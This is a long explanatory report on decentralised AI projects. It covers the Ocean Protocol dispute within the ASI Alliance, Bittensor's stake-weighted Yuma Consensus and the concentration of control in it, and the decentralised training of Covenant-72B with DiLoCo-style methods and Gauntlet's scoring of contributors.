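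Ocean saw those 110 million FET as a debt. *Ocean Protocol Denies Token Theft Allegations as ASI Alliance Rift Deepens* (Okoth, 2025) reports Ocean's claim that the merger agreement required Fetch.ai to put 110.9 million FET into the bridge and that Fetch.ai had not done so. About 270 million OCEAN, worth 117 million FET at the fixed rate, remained unconverted in more than 37,000 wallets. Without Fetch.ai's payment, the bridge could have converted only a small part of them.

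Whatever Ocean's leaders had done, the owners of those wallets had mostly just believed the partners when they said there was no hurry. They had no vote on the merger in 2024 or on the suspension of the bridge in 2025.

### From accusations to a New York court

In mid-October Sheikh wrote that if Ocean had done this as a stand-alone project, people would call it a "rug pull", the industry's term for founders taking investors' money and disappearing. He offered $250,000 to anyone who could identify the people who signed for OceanDAO's wallet and show their links to Ocean's foundation. Sheikh chaired the alliance, so his need to advertise for this information suggests that the partners knew little about one another's treasuries.

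Ocean called the allegations false and libellous. It argued mainly that neither OceanDAO nor Ocean Expeditions had signed the merger agreement. On this view, the reserve belonged to an independent body with no obligations to the alliance. Ocean Protocol told its followers that the treasury was "safe, intact" and would continue to serve the Ocean community.

Towards the end of October the two sides seemed close to a deal. Sheikh offered to drop every legal claim if Ocean returned the tokens, and GeoStaking, a company that helps run Fetch.ai's network, said Ocean was willing to return them once it had a written proposal. Some news outlets announced that the dispute was over, but one such article, Coinpedia's *Fetch.ai and Ocean Protocol End $120M Token Dispute, Avoid Legal Battle*, describes only Sheikh's conditional offer. A few days later Ocean published a statement saying that the tokens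 belonged to Ocean Expeditions.

Fetch.ai's company Fetch Compute and three token holders filed a class action in the federal court in Manhattan on 4 November 2025. CryptoSlate's *Crypto's flagship AI project fractures* describes the complaint. The defendants are Ocean's foundation, OceanDAO, Ocean Expeditions, Pon, McConaghy and a third co-founder, Christina Pon. The claims include fraud, conspiracy and breach of contract. The plaintiffs say the defendants promised that the reserve would go to the community under automatic rules, then took control of it and sold about 263 million FET, more than 10% of the FET in circulation. They want damages and the return of any profits. A lawyer for Ocean's foundation said the suit seemed "designed for consumption on social media".

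The parties had not settled by early 2026, despite some reports that they had. Law360's *Fetch Compute, Inc. et al v. Pon et al* (2025), which follows the court's records, shows that Ocean's founders were still contesting the case in late February. They argued that a New York court had no jurisdiction over defendants based in Romania and Germany, or over the decentralised organisation. Datawallet still described the litigation as unresolved in June 2026.

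The argument about jurisdiction could matter beyond this case. People can sue a company where it is registered. If a DAO has no registered home, and a court accepts that as a defence, someone who believes its keyholders took the community's money may first have to find out who they are and where they live, as Sheikh tried to do by offering a reward.

### Why the partners say it failed

Ocean says it joined on the promise that every member would control its own assets, and that its partners broke this promise. According to Datawallet's summary of Ocean's account, Ocean had wanted to leave as early as April 2024. Ocean accuses Fetch.ai and SingularityNET of selling so many tokens that they drained the market, and of closing the OCEAN bridge in August 2025 without its consent. Hayes, in *Beyond the Token Merger*, adds the complaints that Fetch.ai pressed Ocean to convert its treasury into FET,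 and that the alliance's governance was "administratively heavy, slow" and focused more on show than on products. Fetch.ai and SingularityNET dispute these descriptions.

According to the alliance, Ocean used the merger to convert a reserve of OCEAN tokens that few people would have bought into a token with a much larger market, and then left. The alliance's directors blamed Ocean for damage to the price and to the alliance's reputation. Goertzel was milder in public, saying that some of Ocean's actions had "very unpleasantly surprised" him and that he would leave the legal side to lawyers.

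Both accounts have weak points. Ocean says the reserve was independent, but Pon, who founded Ocean and represented it on the council, was the sole director of the body that held it. Ocean also says it resisted pressure to convert the treasury into FET, yet the keyholders converted nearly all of it on a single day. The alliance rightly asked Ocean to point to any vote that had authorised the conversion or the later transfers, because the answer would be strong evidence of whether OceanDAO operated as a DAO. But Ocean was not the only member with this problem, since SingularityNET's foundation also held the keys to its community's wallets.

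The alliance's case is weaker on the price. On the day of the swap, 286 million FET were worth $191 million, or about 67 cents each. FET had peaked at $3.45 in March 2024, so it had lost four fifths of its value before anyone could have sold FET from the reserve. By the end of October 2025 it was down to about 26 cents. Sales from the reserve could explain part of that second fall, but not the much larger first one.

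### A shared token with separate treasuries

The merger let each treasury pass the cost of its sales on to the other communities. If Ocean's keyholders had sold 661 million OCEAN before the merger, the token's price would have collapsed and Ocean's own supporters would have taken the loss. After the merger, the keyholders could swap the tokens for FET and sell that instead. Only 23% of the combined supply was for OCEAN holders, so the other two communities would take more than three quarters of the loss from any fall in price that a sale caused, while Ocean's reserve kept the proceeds. Fetch.ai and SingularityNET had the same incentive with their own reserves, which makes Ocean's accusation against them at least plausible.

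Token holders could do little about this. Their votes in April 2024 decided whether to create the shared token but gave them no power over the wallets that could flood its market. A monthly limit on how much each treasury could convert and sell would have helped. SingularityNET's Supervisory Council proposed similar limits on spending by the project's own bodies.

The partners also left a gap in the agreement. The Vision Paper set out what would happen to about 700 million OCEAN, but according to Ocean, the partners did not get a signature from OceanDAO, which held the tokens. The New York court may still decide that Ocean's public statements bound OceanDAO.

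The members also did not agree on a workable way to part. The founding announcement told community members that they were free to leave at any time, but it didn't specify what a departing project would owe the others, or who would keep the bridge open for holders who hadn't swapped their tokens. Ocean refers to an adjudicator's findings, so there was some procedure for disputes. Ocean says it offered to publish the findings and that Sheikh refused. They did not end the dispute, and the token holders whose money was at stake could not read them.

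In the partners' defence, their independence probably made the merger possible. Pon described non-coercion and the right to one's own property as core principles of decentralisation, and Ocean might never have joined if it had needed its partners' permission to spend its treasury. Even so, it would have been better for everyone to learn in 2024 that Ocean would not accept the conditions a shared token requires.

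### The alliance in late 2026

Fetch.ai, SingularityNET and CUDOS remain, with Sheikh as chairman and Goertzel as chief executive. Datawallet lists their main products. Fetch.ai runs ASI:One, a website where people give tasks to AI agents, and in February 2025 it released ASI-1 Mini, a language model that can run on two graphics processors. CUDOS supplies the hardware for ASI:Cloud, which rents out computing power and runs models for customers. By late 2025, ASI:Cloud had just over 1,000 users running models, few for a project that hopes to compete with the largest technology companies. ASI:Create, a tool for building agents, went to a closed group of testers in February 2026. ASI:Chain was still in DevNet in July, with its full launch planned for as late as early 2027.

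The token has not recovered, and in June 2026 it traded at about 20 cents, some 94% below its peak. Part of the recent selling was unrelated to Ocean. In 2025 Interactive Strength, a fitness equipment maker, announced a $500 million plan to hold FET as a company reserve. According to the anonymous Crypto AI Tracker's *Artificial Superintelligence Alliance* (2026), the scheme later defaulted, which forced the sale of about 83 million FET.

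A theft in September 2026 showed how much still depended on a few keys. *$2M stolen in triple attack on Fetch.ai, NuNet, and SingularityNET* (Toon, 2026) reports that an attacker with keys from the alliance's projects took 8.7 million FET from a Fetch.ai bridge, created 400 million of NuNet's tokens and, a few hours later, created 900 million AGIX, nearly half as many as had existed at the time of the merger. The swap had no deadline, so AGIX still had a market price and was worth forging.

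The thief made about $2.25 million. More than half came from the stolen FET, because the forged tokens had so few buyers that 500 million of one kind sold for $30. Bitquery, which traced the theft, found that the thief had also emptied 16 other wallets, four of which it had earlier identified as belonging to SingularityNET or NuNet staff. When Bitquery published its report, the projects had still not replaced most of the signing keys.

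## Bittensor: paying for machine intelligence by weighted vote

SingularityNET's customers have to judge the quality of an AI service's work themselves. On Bittensor, other participants score the work, and the network pays for it in new tokens according to those scores. Each scorer's vote is weighted by the stake behind it, so the results depend on who has the most tokens and whether those people are honest.

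Jacob Steeves, a former Google engineer, founded Bittensor in 2019. He adapted the design of Bitcoin, where miners earn coins by running computers that process transactions (Fortune, 2025). Bittensor's miners do AI work instead and earn its token, TAO.

### Miners, validators and delegators

Bittensor has 128 subnets, each of which pays for one kind of work, such as generating images, predicting how proteins fold or collecting data. Each subnet has at most 256 participants. Miners do the work, and validators test and score the miners (Maymin, 2026, *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets*). On a translation subnet, for example, a validator might send every miner the same paragraph, compare the translations and give the best one the highest score. Whoever creates a subnet owns it and writes the rules for its miners and validators.

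The network created one TAO every 12 seconds until December 2025 and has created half as much since. Maymin, a finance researcher who co-owns a project on Bittensor, calculates that this was worth about $1.2 million a day at March 2026 prices. Within each subnet, miners received 41% of the payments, validators 41% and the owner 18%. Since October 2026, according to Bittensor's *Releases*, owners have been able to change the split once a week, as long as miners get at least 33%, validators at most 50% and the owner at most 33%.

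People who hold TAO but don't want to judge AI work can become delegators, who stake their tokens behind a validator and share its income. *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) gives the formula for dividing that income. Suppose a validator earns 50 tokens and charges a commission of 10%. It keeps 5 and shares out 45, so a delegator who supplied a fifth of the validator's stake receives 9. The delegator's tokens also add to the validator's voting weight, so delegators help choose who judges the miners' work, though they may never have looked at that work themselves.

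The network needs a vote because nobody can prove that a miner's work, such as a translation, is good. Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus* contrasts this problem with that of networks that sell file storage, where a cryptographic proof can establish that a computer still has the file. Honest validators may disagree about a translation, which makes it hard to spot a dishonest one who gives a high score to a miner they secretly own.

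### How the vote sets a miner's pay

Bittensor's procedure for turning scores into payments is called Yuma Consensus. It runs at regular intervals on each subnet:

1. Each validator divides a total score of 1 among the miners.
2. For each miner, the blockchain finds the highest score that validators with at least half the stake gave or exceeded. This stake-weighted median becomes the miner's ceiling.
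3. The blockchain cuts every score above the ceiling down to it, and leaves lower scores alone.
4. It multiplies each remaining score by the validator's share of the stake, and adds up the results to get the miner's total.
5. It divides that total by the sum of all the miners' totals, which gives the miner's share of the pay.

Let Sᵢ be validator i's share of the stake and Wᵢⱼ its score for miner j. The ceiling Cⱼ is the largest score w such that validators who together hold at least half the stake each gave miner j at least w. The miner's total is Rⱼ = Σᵢ Sᵢ × min(Wᵢⱼ, Cⱼ). According to Bittensor, the holders of the network's master keys can change the one-half threshold, but subnet owners cannot.

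Suppose a subnet has ten equally good miners, and every honest validator gives each of them a weight of 0.1. A colluding validator secretly owns one of the miners and gives it a weight of 1.0 and the other nine zero.

If the colluder has 40% of the stake, only a minority of the stake supports any score above 0.1, so the ceiling is 0.1 and the blockchain cuts the colluder's score from 1.0 to 0.1. The miner's total is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.1. Without the ceiling, it would have been 0.46. If the colluder has 60%, it is the majority, so the ceiling is 1.0 and the blockchain leaves the colluder's score unchanged. The total is 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 1.0 = 0.64.

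| | Colluder has 40% of the stake | Colluder has 60% of the stake |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling for the colluder's miner | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Total for the colluder's miner | 0.1 | 0.64 |
| Ceiling for each of the other nine | 0.1 | 0 |
| Total for each of the other nine | 0.06 | 0 |
| Share of miners' pay that goes to the colluder's miner | 16% | 100% |

With 60% of the stake, the colluder takes all the miners' pay. It gives the other nine miners a score of 0, and because it holds most of the stake, that score becomes their ceiling. The blockchain then cuts the honest validators' scores of 0.1 to 0. With 40% of the stake, the colluder's miner still gets 16% of the pay instead of the 10% it deserves. The procedure lowers high scores but never raises low ones, so the colluder's zeros still count against the other nine.

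Validators' pay depends on their "bonds" with miners. A validator's bond with a miner is its share of all the stake-weighted support for that miner, and the validator earns the same share of what validators receive for the miner's work. A penalty reduces the bonds of validators who score a miner above the ceiling. At the maximum penalty, and ignoring Bittensor's averaging over time, the colluder with 40% of the stake gets about 6% of the validators' pay. With 60% it gets about 94%, so the minority gets about 6% whether or not it is honest.

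Bittensor's documentation states this limit, saying that protection applies only when honest validators have most of the stake. Its simulations use "majority" and "honest" interchangeably. In one simulation, even an honest group with 70% of the stake could maintain its share only if its own miners deserved more than 75% of the total score.

Paying validators to agree also gives them a reason to copy one another's scores without testing any miners. To make this harder, Bittensor lets validators encrypt their scores so that nobody can read them until later. The ceiling also holds down the score a validator gives a good new miner before the others recognise it. Bonds partly make up for this. At each step the network typically combines 10% of the new bond with 90% of the old one, so early supporters still have an advantage when the rest catch up.

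### How few wallets make a majority

Lui and Sun tested whether stake was spread widely enough for the vote to be safe. They collected 6.66 million daily records from March 2023 to 12 February 2025, covering 121,567 wallets and all 64 subnets that existed at the time. In the median subnet, the top 1% of wallets held about 90% of the stake. In over half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets could together form a majority. Concentration was lower in subnets that were older or had more participants.

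They also calculated the Gini coefficient for stake, which averaged 0.98 across Bittensor's subnets. This measure of inequality runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, towards 1, when one holder has nearly everything. It is half the average difference between two holders picked at random (the same holder can be picked twice), divided by the average holding. If four validators have 1, 1, 1 and 7 tokens, the average difference is 2.25 and the average holding is 2.5, so the coefficient is 1.125 ÷ 2.5 = 0.45.

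This figure is less informative than it looks. In the example of four validators, the Gini coefficient is a moderate 0.45, even though one validator has 70% of the tokens and sets every ceiling. Motepalli and Jacobsen (2023) point out in *How Does Stake Distribution Influence Consensus?* that a network with a single validator would have a Gini coefficient of 0. Very high figures are also common among tokens. In *The Same Ledger, Different Verdicts*, Liu, Ji and Lin (2026) found 0.990 for the token of Chainlink, a data service, and 0.998 for that of Uniswap, an exchange. For Uniswap's token, different reasonable choices about whom to count changed another standard measure of concentration by a factor of 21 but hardly changed the Gini coefficient.

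The choice of whom to count matters for Bittensor too. Lui and Sun's headline figures include miners, who do not need a large stake to work. Among validators alone, the top 1% still held about 66% of the stake in the median subnet. Some subnets in the data had 10,000 to 20,000 wallets, far more than a subnet has places for, so the total must include many wallets that had come and gone. Counting them shrinks the fraction of wallets needed for a majority. A large validator may also be voting with the tokens of thousands of delegators, who could move them elsewhere if they were unhappy.

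Lui and Sun then asked whether the network pays for good work. A correlation of 1 means two quantities rise together perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

| | Reward and stake | Reward and performance |
|---|---|---|
| Validators | 0.80–0.95 | about 0.50 |
| Miners | 0.50–0.80 | 0.10–0.30 |

They conclude that the network mainly rewards wealth. This is true of validators, and Bittensor designed the system that way. The evidence about miners is weaker. Yuma Consensus does not count a miner's own stake when setting its pay. Successful miners may simply keep their earnings as stake, in which case the rewards produce the stake. Miners with a large stake might also own validators that favour them. The correlation is consistent with both explanations.

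Lui and Sun's measure of performance is also a problem. They use miners' "trust" scores, but under the formula in Bittensor's documentation, trust is the fraction of a miner's score that remains after the ceiling is applied. If every validator gives a poor miner 0.01, no score exceeds the ceiling and the miner has perfect trust. Trust and pay could therefore be weakly linked even in a network that pays good miners well. A better test would compare pay with an independent check of quality, such as professional translators' ratings of the miners' work.

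Both researchers work for FLock.io, another decentralised AI company, so they have a commercial interest in finding faults in Bittensor. Their data are public, so anyone can repeat the calculations. Their finding that stake is concentrated does not depend on how they interpret trust.

As a remedy, they propose ignoring any stake above the 88th percentile of wallets. In their simulations, this raised the fraction of wallets needed for a majority from between 1% and 2% to about 20%. Motepalli and Jacobsen, who found heavy concentration on ten other blockchains, suggest counting the square root of each stake instead. A large holder could weaken either remedy by splitting tokens among several wallets, as with SingularityNET's quadratic voting, though on Bittensor each wallet would need its own place as a validator.

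### From a committee to a market

Lui and Sun ended their data collection in February 2025 because Bittensor was changing its rules the next day. Until then, the 64 largest validators had voted on how to divide new TAO among the subnets. Each subnet now has its own token, and the market for these tokens determines how new TAO is divided.

Each subnet token trades against TAO in an automatic pool, which keeps the product of its two reserves constant. Suppose a pool contains 1,000 TAO and 10,000 subnet tokens, so a token costs 0.1 TAO. An investor who pays 100 TAO receives 909 tokens, because the pool then holds 1,100 TAO and 9,091 tokens, whose product is still about 10 million. The price rises by 21%, to 0.121 TAO. In a pool ten times as large, the same payment would raise the price by only 2%.

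The network at first gave more new TAO to subnets with higher token prices. In November 2025 it began to favour those with the largest net inflow of money, and in July 2026 it returned to prices. The committee no longer votes directly on how new TAO is divided, but wealth is still an advantage. Under either rule, a rich investor can raise a subnet's income by buying its token, or lower it by selling, and small subnets are the easiest to influence.

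Large validators can also use the same stake to vote in more than one subnet. TAO that people stake on the "root" network, without choosing a subnet, counts towards votes in every subnet at 18% of its value, according to Learn Bittensor. For example, a validator with 1,000 of a subnet's tokens and 10,000 TAO on root votes there with a weight of 2,800. Nearly half of all TAO was on root in July 2026.

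Measurements made since the change are less informative about voting power than Lui and Sun's. FlowSniper Research (2026), part of a firm that sells a trading product, compared the 25 largest validators on all 128 subnets. Four of them gave delegators the best results on 91% of the subnets, and one of the four came first on 52%. The same few validators therefore do well almost everywhere, which would tend to attract more delegators to them, but the comparison does not show how much stake they have.

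FlowSniper also warned about a plan to invest the dividends from root in a selection of subnet tokens, because the leading validators would gain influence over which subnets receive money. Bittensor went ahead, and in August 2026 it let root validators choose the tokens, with at most one sixteenth in any one subnet. Some of the old committee's influence has therefore returned through token purchases. Another option, still in preparation, would let a subnet base its miners' pay on the scores of the single validator with the most stake.

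### The halt of July 2024

Yuma Consensus determines how much miners earn, but not who can change the blockchain's software or switch it off. A theft in July 2024 partly showed who can. Someone had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, as version 6.12.2 of Bittensor's software. Manifold's *Bittensor PyPi Hack* dates that version's release to 22 May, so the thief had about six weeks to gain access to wallets before emptying them.

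According to The Block's *Bittensor identifies vulnerability behind $8 million exploit in post-mortem*, the thief began moving money at 7:06 p.m. on 2 July, and the Opentensor Foundation, the organisation behind Bittensor, noticed an unusual volume of transfers 20 minutes later. At 7:41 the foundation put the network's validators behind a firewall and the blockchain into "safe mode", which stopped all transactions. By then, according to Manifold, the thief had been sending money out through a bridge to another network for about 20 minutes.

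Bitcoinist says that the machines behind the firewall belonged to Opentensor. They were blockchain validators, which add blocks to the shared record and are distinct from the subnet validators that score miners. Bittensor had tens of thousands of participants, but one organisation could freeze everybody's tokens in 15 minutes without a vote. The victims were probably glad of this, since the thief could have continued if nobody had been able to stop the network.

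The halt affected the blockchain but not the AI models. Miners run their models on their own computers, which the firewall did not reach, so they could have kept answering requests from anyone who contacted them directly. A long halt would cut off their income from Bittensor, and most would presumably leave, but a miner with another source of money would not need to stop. The foundation's power over the blockchain might therefore be of little use if one of the models were dangerous.

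### Covenant AI's exit

On 9 April 2026, Covenant AI, which ran three subnets, announced that it was leaving Bittensor. It had recently trained Covenant-72B, a large language model, with the help of more than 70 independent contributors. Unchained credits the model with a 90% rise in TAO's price in March. Within two hours of the announcement, the price fell from $338 to $285.

Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, said that Steeves had never given up control of Bittensor. Three people, whom Bittensor calls the Triumvirate, hold the keys needed to approve upgrades. Dare said that Steeves controlled this group in practice and changed the network whenever he liked, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). Dare also accused Steeves of punishing Covenant by suspending payments to its subnets, removing its power to moderate its own chat channels, retiring its infrastructure,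 and selling its tokens during conflicts. Two years earlier, participants in SingularityNET had also used the phrase "decentralization theatre" about their merger vote.

Steeves replied the next day that he could not suspend payments and had no privileges beyond those of any TAO holder, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). He said he had sold some of his tokens in Covenant's subnets because they were not running, and that the sales came to less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams. He also said he had briefly stopped Dare from deleting posts that he described as honest criticism, and had later restored the ability. He said he did not know what the charge about infrastructure meant.

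The two accounts of the payments are partly compatible. In April 2026 a subnet's income depended on the flow of money into its token, so Steeves could reduce Covenant's income by selling its tokens, without any special power. He acknowledged that his sales had this effect. Trading records cannot show whether he meant to punish Covenant, but if he reported the size of his sales correctly, they were small enough to be a weak form of pressure.

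Steeves did not address the larger charge about the Triumvirate in that reply. On the day Covenant left, an anonymous website called Tao Papers published internal documents and an analysis of blockchain records. According to Unchained, the site claims that Steeves controlled the infrastructure that proposed, first signed and deployed 38 of the network's 41 upgrades between 2023 and 2026, and that the other two keyholders added their signatures within minutes, without public discussion. Steeves has disputed the claims, according to BSCN. Outsiders can check the timing, because the blockchain records which keys signed an upgrade and when, but they have to rely on the site's other evidence for who was using each key.

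Bittensor largely concedes Dare's general point in its own developer documentation, so the point does not depend on these documents. The foundation appointed the members of the Triumvirate, who have held their keys since early in the network's history, and Bittensor describes the arrangement as a "centralized model" that helped it get started. The three keyholders could still check one another if each examined an upgrade before signing. If the site is right that they signed within minutes, they seem not to have done so, unless they had reviewed the changes privately beforehand.

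TAO Daily's *Subnet Owners Respond to the Covenant Exit* reports that several other subnet owners rejected Dare's account and said they would stay. They know the network well, but their income depends on its reputation and on decisions the Triumvirate can make, so their support is not strong evidence about who is in charge.

### Reforms after the exit

Steeves first responded to the exit by proposing that subnet owners could lose their position. According to TAO Daily, he argued on a community call that almost everything on Bittensor could change except the key that identified a subnet's owner. An owner could leave and still collect 18% of the payments.

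The new system measures "conviction", which grows with the number of subnet tokens that people lock and the time they keep them locked. Under the first version of the rule, from July 2026, ownership of a subnet passed to the key with the most conviction if the subnet was more than a year old and total conviction exceeded 10% of its tokens (Arbos, *The V431 Upgrade*, 2026). In August, Bittensor raised the threshold to 18% and required a single key to reach it, according to Taostats' *Runtime 447 (release v447)* (2026).

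Suppose a subnet has a million eligible tokens and a challenger permanently locks 200,000. At the July rates, the challenger's conviction reaches 63% of that amount after 43 days and 86% after 86 days. It passes the required 180,000 after about 99 days. The owner has a large advantage because conviction behind the owner's key counts in full immediately. An owner who sees the challenge coming can lock slightly more than 200,000 tokens on the last day and keep the subnet.

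This rule would help when a subnet's owner is absent, but it makes ownership depend on money and patience rather than the ability to run the subnet. One owner told TAO Daily that taking over a low-value subnet might be cheaper than buying a place for a new one. The rule also does not change the Triumvirate's powers.

Another reform makes upgrades easier to inspect. An automated system now tests each change on a copy of the live network and builds the software, and the keyholders sign that exact version. NewReleases' *github RaoFoundation/subtensor v452*, a record of an August upgrade, includes instructions for building the software independently and comparing the result. This makes it harder to hide a change, but outsiders still cannot block one they dislike.

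A plan to divide up the Triumvirate's power was already under way before Covenant left. In February 2026, TAO Daily's *Church of Rao Calls for Broader Community Input* described months of internal debate and limited participation by the community. Learn Bittensor's *Governance Plan* (2026) sets out the result:

1. One of up to 20 approved proposers submits a change.
2. The Triumvirate has seven days to vote, and two of its three members must approve.
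3. Up to 32 reviewers then have between 24 and 48 hours to respond. Half the seats go to the largest stakers and half to the owners of the subnets with the highest token prices.
4. The change takes effect immediately if at least 75% of the reviewers vote for it, and fails if at least 51% vote against it. Otherwise it takes effect when the time runs out.

Stopping a change would take 17 of the 32 reviewers' votes, so a change opposed by 16 would still go through if the other 16 did not vote. The reviewers could block the Triumvirate for the first time, which is a gain, but they could not propose anything themselves. Miners, ordinary delegators and people outside the network would have no seats.

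Bittensor had not carried out the plan when it updated the page in August 2026, and its release notes through October do not mention the plan. Bittensor's *Governance* states that there is "no on-chain voting today", because the developers removed an older senate in which the largest validators could vote. The three foundation keys still control upgrades and other privileged operations.

According to BSCN, Steeves argues that Bitcoin had to be fully decentralised from the start to resist financial control, whereas AI has not yet faced the same pressure from regulators, so Bittensor can grow first and decentralise later. Central control has had practical advantages for the young network, since it allowed the foundation to stop the theft in 2024 and made possible about a dozen upgrades between July and October 2026. But the Opentensor Foundation (2023) listed the decentralisation of its master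 keys on a roadmap for 2023 and 2024, and Steeves now expects decentralisation to be finished around December 2027. If the network grows in the meantime, control over it will be more valuable, and the people who have it will have more reason to keep it.

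## Training a large model on computers with no common owner

SingularityNET's marketplace pays for the work of AI models that are already trained. Training a model is harder to spread among strangers, because the machines have to exchange huge amounts of data while they work. Covenant AI did so on Bittensor shortly before leaving the network. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes how a changing group of outside participants trained a language model over the internet with 72 billion parameters, or weights.

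### Why training usually happens in one place

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. After each batch of text, the training software works out how to adjust every weight to improve the predictions. These adjustments are called the gradient. To save time, a company puts copies of the model on many chips and gives each copy different text. The chips must combine their gradients before the next step, or the copies will start to differ. The chips update one another several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*.

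A gradient contains one number for every weight. With 72 billion weights and two bytes per number, it takes up 144 gigabytes, or 1,152 gigabits. A connection that uploads 100 megabits per second needs about 3.2 hours to send it once. Covenant-72B went through about 186,000 training steps. If the participants had sent a full gradient after every step, the uploads alone would have taken 68 years.

Data centres have much faster links. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, put the speed at tens of gigabytes per second between machines and hundreds between chips in the same machine. At 50 gigabytes per second, the same gradient takes about three seconds to send. Engineers arrange the work so that the heaviest traffic uses the fastest links.

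Having a single owner also makes faults in a data centre easier to handle. Each chip needs results from the others before it can continue, so one faulty chip can stall the whole run. When Meta trained its Llama 3 405B model on 16,384 chips, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, roughly one every three hours. Meta could replace the faulty part and restart from a saved copy. A run that relies on strangers' computers also has to cope with people withdrawing their machines without warning.

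### Train alone, then average

The usual remedy is to communicate less often. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, a Google DeepMind paper, let each participant train alone for many steps before comparing results. Everyone starts a round with the same weights, θ. Participant r trains for H steps on its own share of the text, ends up with weights θᵣ, and sends only the difference, Δᵣ = θ − θᵣ. The new shared weights are then

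θ′ = θ − α × (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_R) / R

where R is the number of participants and α sets how far the model moves. Suppose one weight starts at 2.0, and three participants finish the round with 1.7, 1.9 and 1.5. The differences are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.5, with an average of 0.3. If α is 1, the new weight is 1.7, the plain average of the three results. DiLoCo itself also carries over some of the movement from earlier rounds, which improves the model.

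Participants communicate once every H training steps instead of after every step, so they send H times less data. Using eight participants, Douillard and colleagues matched the quality of ordinary training with 500 times less communication.

Covenant AI used a successor called SparseLoCo, which also shrinks each message. It divides the differences into groups of 4,096 and sends only the 64 largest in each group, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. Each group takes 896 bits, 146 times fewer than the 131,072 needed to send the full list at 32 bits per number. Covenant's participants also trained for 30 steps between messages, so they sent about 4,400 times less data than if they had exchanged full 32-bit gradients at every step. An update for the whole model was about 2 gigabytes, which takes under three minutes to send at 100 megabits per second.

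Each participant keeps the small differences it has not sent, reduces them by 5% and adds them to the next round's differences. If one weight shifts by 0.02 in every round, the change may be too small to send at first, but by the tenth round it has built up to about 0.16 and is more likely to be among the largest 64.

Training copies of a model separately is less efficient because the copies drift apart between rounds, and averaging does not fully repair this. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates the harm from figures in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025). Going from one participant to eight does as much harm as cutting the computation by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase did the same harm, a run with 10,000 participants would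 need about six times as much computation as a centralised one. Epoch AI calls this extrapolation naive, and nobody has tested it at anything like that size.

In the original DiLoCo, participants still had to wait for the slowest one. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), also from Google DeepMind, removes most of the waiting. A central program combines the updates once a minimum number of participants have reported, giving more weight to updates from participants that have processed more text. A participant that drops out misses some rounds and catches up when it returns.

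### Covenant-72B: participants, hardware and results

Published accounts of Covenant-72B give either about 20 participants, counting a single round, or more than 70, counting the whole run. The system accepted at most 20 updates per round. On average, 24.4 were submitted and 16.9 accepted. At least 70 different account numbers contributed over the whole run. Lidin and colleagues call this a minimum because a number can pass from one owner to another. But one owner can also hold several numbers, so there may have been fewer than 70 independent contributors.

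Anyone could join without approval, but each participant had to own or rent at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips. In each round, participants trained for 20 minutes and then exchanged updates for about 70 seconds, so the chips were training 94.5% of the time.

Lidin and colleagues report connection speeds of up to 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads, which are hard to reconcile with the 70 seconds. In a full round, each participant had to download about 40 gigabytes of other accepted updates, which would take more than ten minutes at that speed. The time would be about right at 500 megabytes per second, but few homes or small offices have such a fast connection.

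The participants trained the model on about 1.1 trillion tokens, nearly all of them web text, followed by 14.2 billion tokens of better material, including instructions, code and mathematics. The table compares the result with two models trained in ordinary data centres, K2 and Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, and with earlier training runs over the internet by two start-ups, Prime Intellect (INTELLECT-1) and Nous Research (Consilience). The scores are percentages of correct answers.

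| Test | Covenant-72B | K2 (65B) | LLaMA-2-70B | INTELLECT-1 (10B) | Consilience (40B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 | 32.7 | 24.2 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 | 44.8 | 31.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 | 70.3 | 63.7 |
| WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 | 63.3 | 57.0 |

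Covenant-72B performs about as well as LLaMA-2-70B, which was trained on nearly twice as much text. Its small lead on MMLU came entirely from the last phase, when the participants trained it on better material. Before that, it scored 62.5, behind both centralised models. The models also differ in their data and training recipes, so the table cannot show how much decentralised training reduced quality. Measuring that would require training the same model on the same text both centrally and across scattered computers.

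LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, so it is a weak comparison for a model published in 2026. Clark writes in *ImportAI 449*, an issue of his newsletter on AI research, that people would have been pleased with Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024. He co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies that such projects hope to rival, but the benchmarks support his judgement.

### How Gauntlet scores work from strangers

An open run needs some way to reject useless or harmful updates. Covenant AI used a system called Gauntlet, which Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, first tried on a model with 1.2 billion parameters. A validator takes a small sample of text, D, and measures the model's loss, L, which is higher when its predictions are worse. It then applies a reduced version of one participant's update and measures the loss again:

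score = L(θ, D) − L(θ − βΔ, D)

Here β is a small number that limits the size of the trial step. If the loss falls from 2.500 to 2.497, the score is 0.003. An update that makes the predictions worse gets a negative score.

Participants can see one another's updates, so a lazy participant might copy one. To prevent this, Gauntlet assigns each participant its own text for the round, and the validator tests the update on both that text and random text. An honest participant's update should improve the model more on the assigned text, because the participant trained on it. A copied update should show no such advantage.

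The validator also runs quick checks on whether the update arrived on time, has the right format and comes from an up-to-date copy of the model. In the 1.2-billion-parameter run, each failure cut a participant's score by a quarter, so four in a row left about 32% of it. Because scores vary a lot from round to round, Gauntlet keeps a running rating for each participant, similar to a chess rating. The system averages only the updates from the highest-rated participants, after adjusting their sizes so that no single update can dominate.

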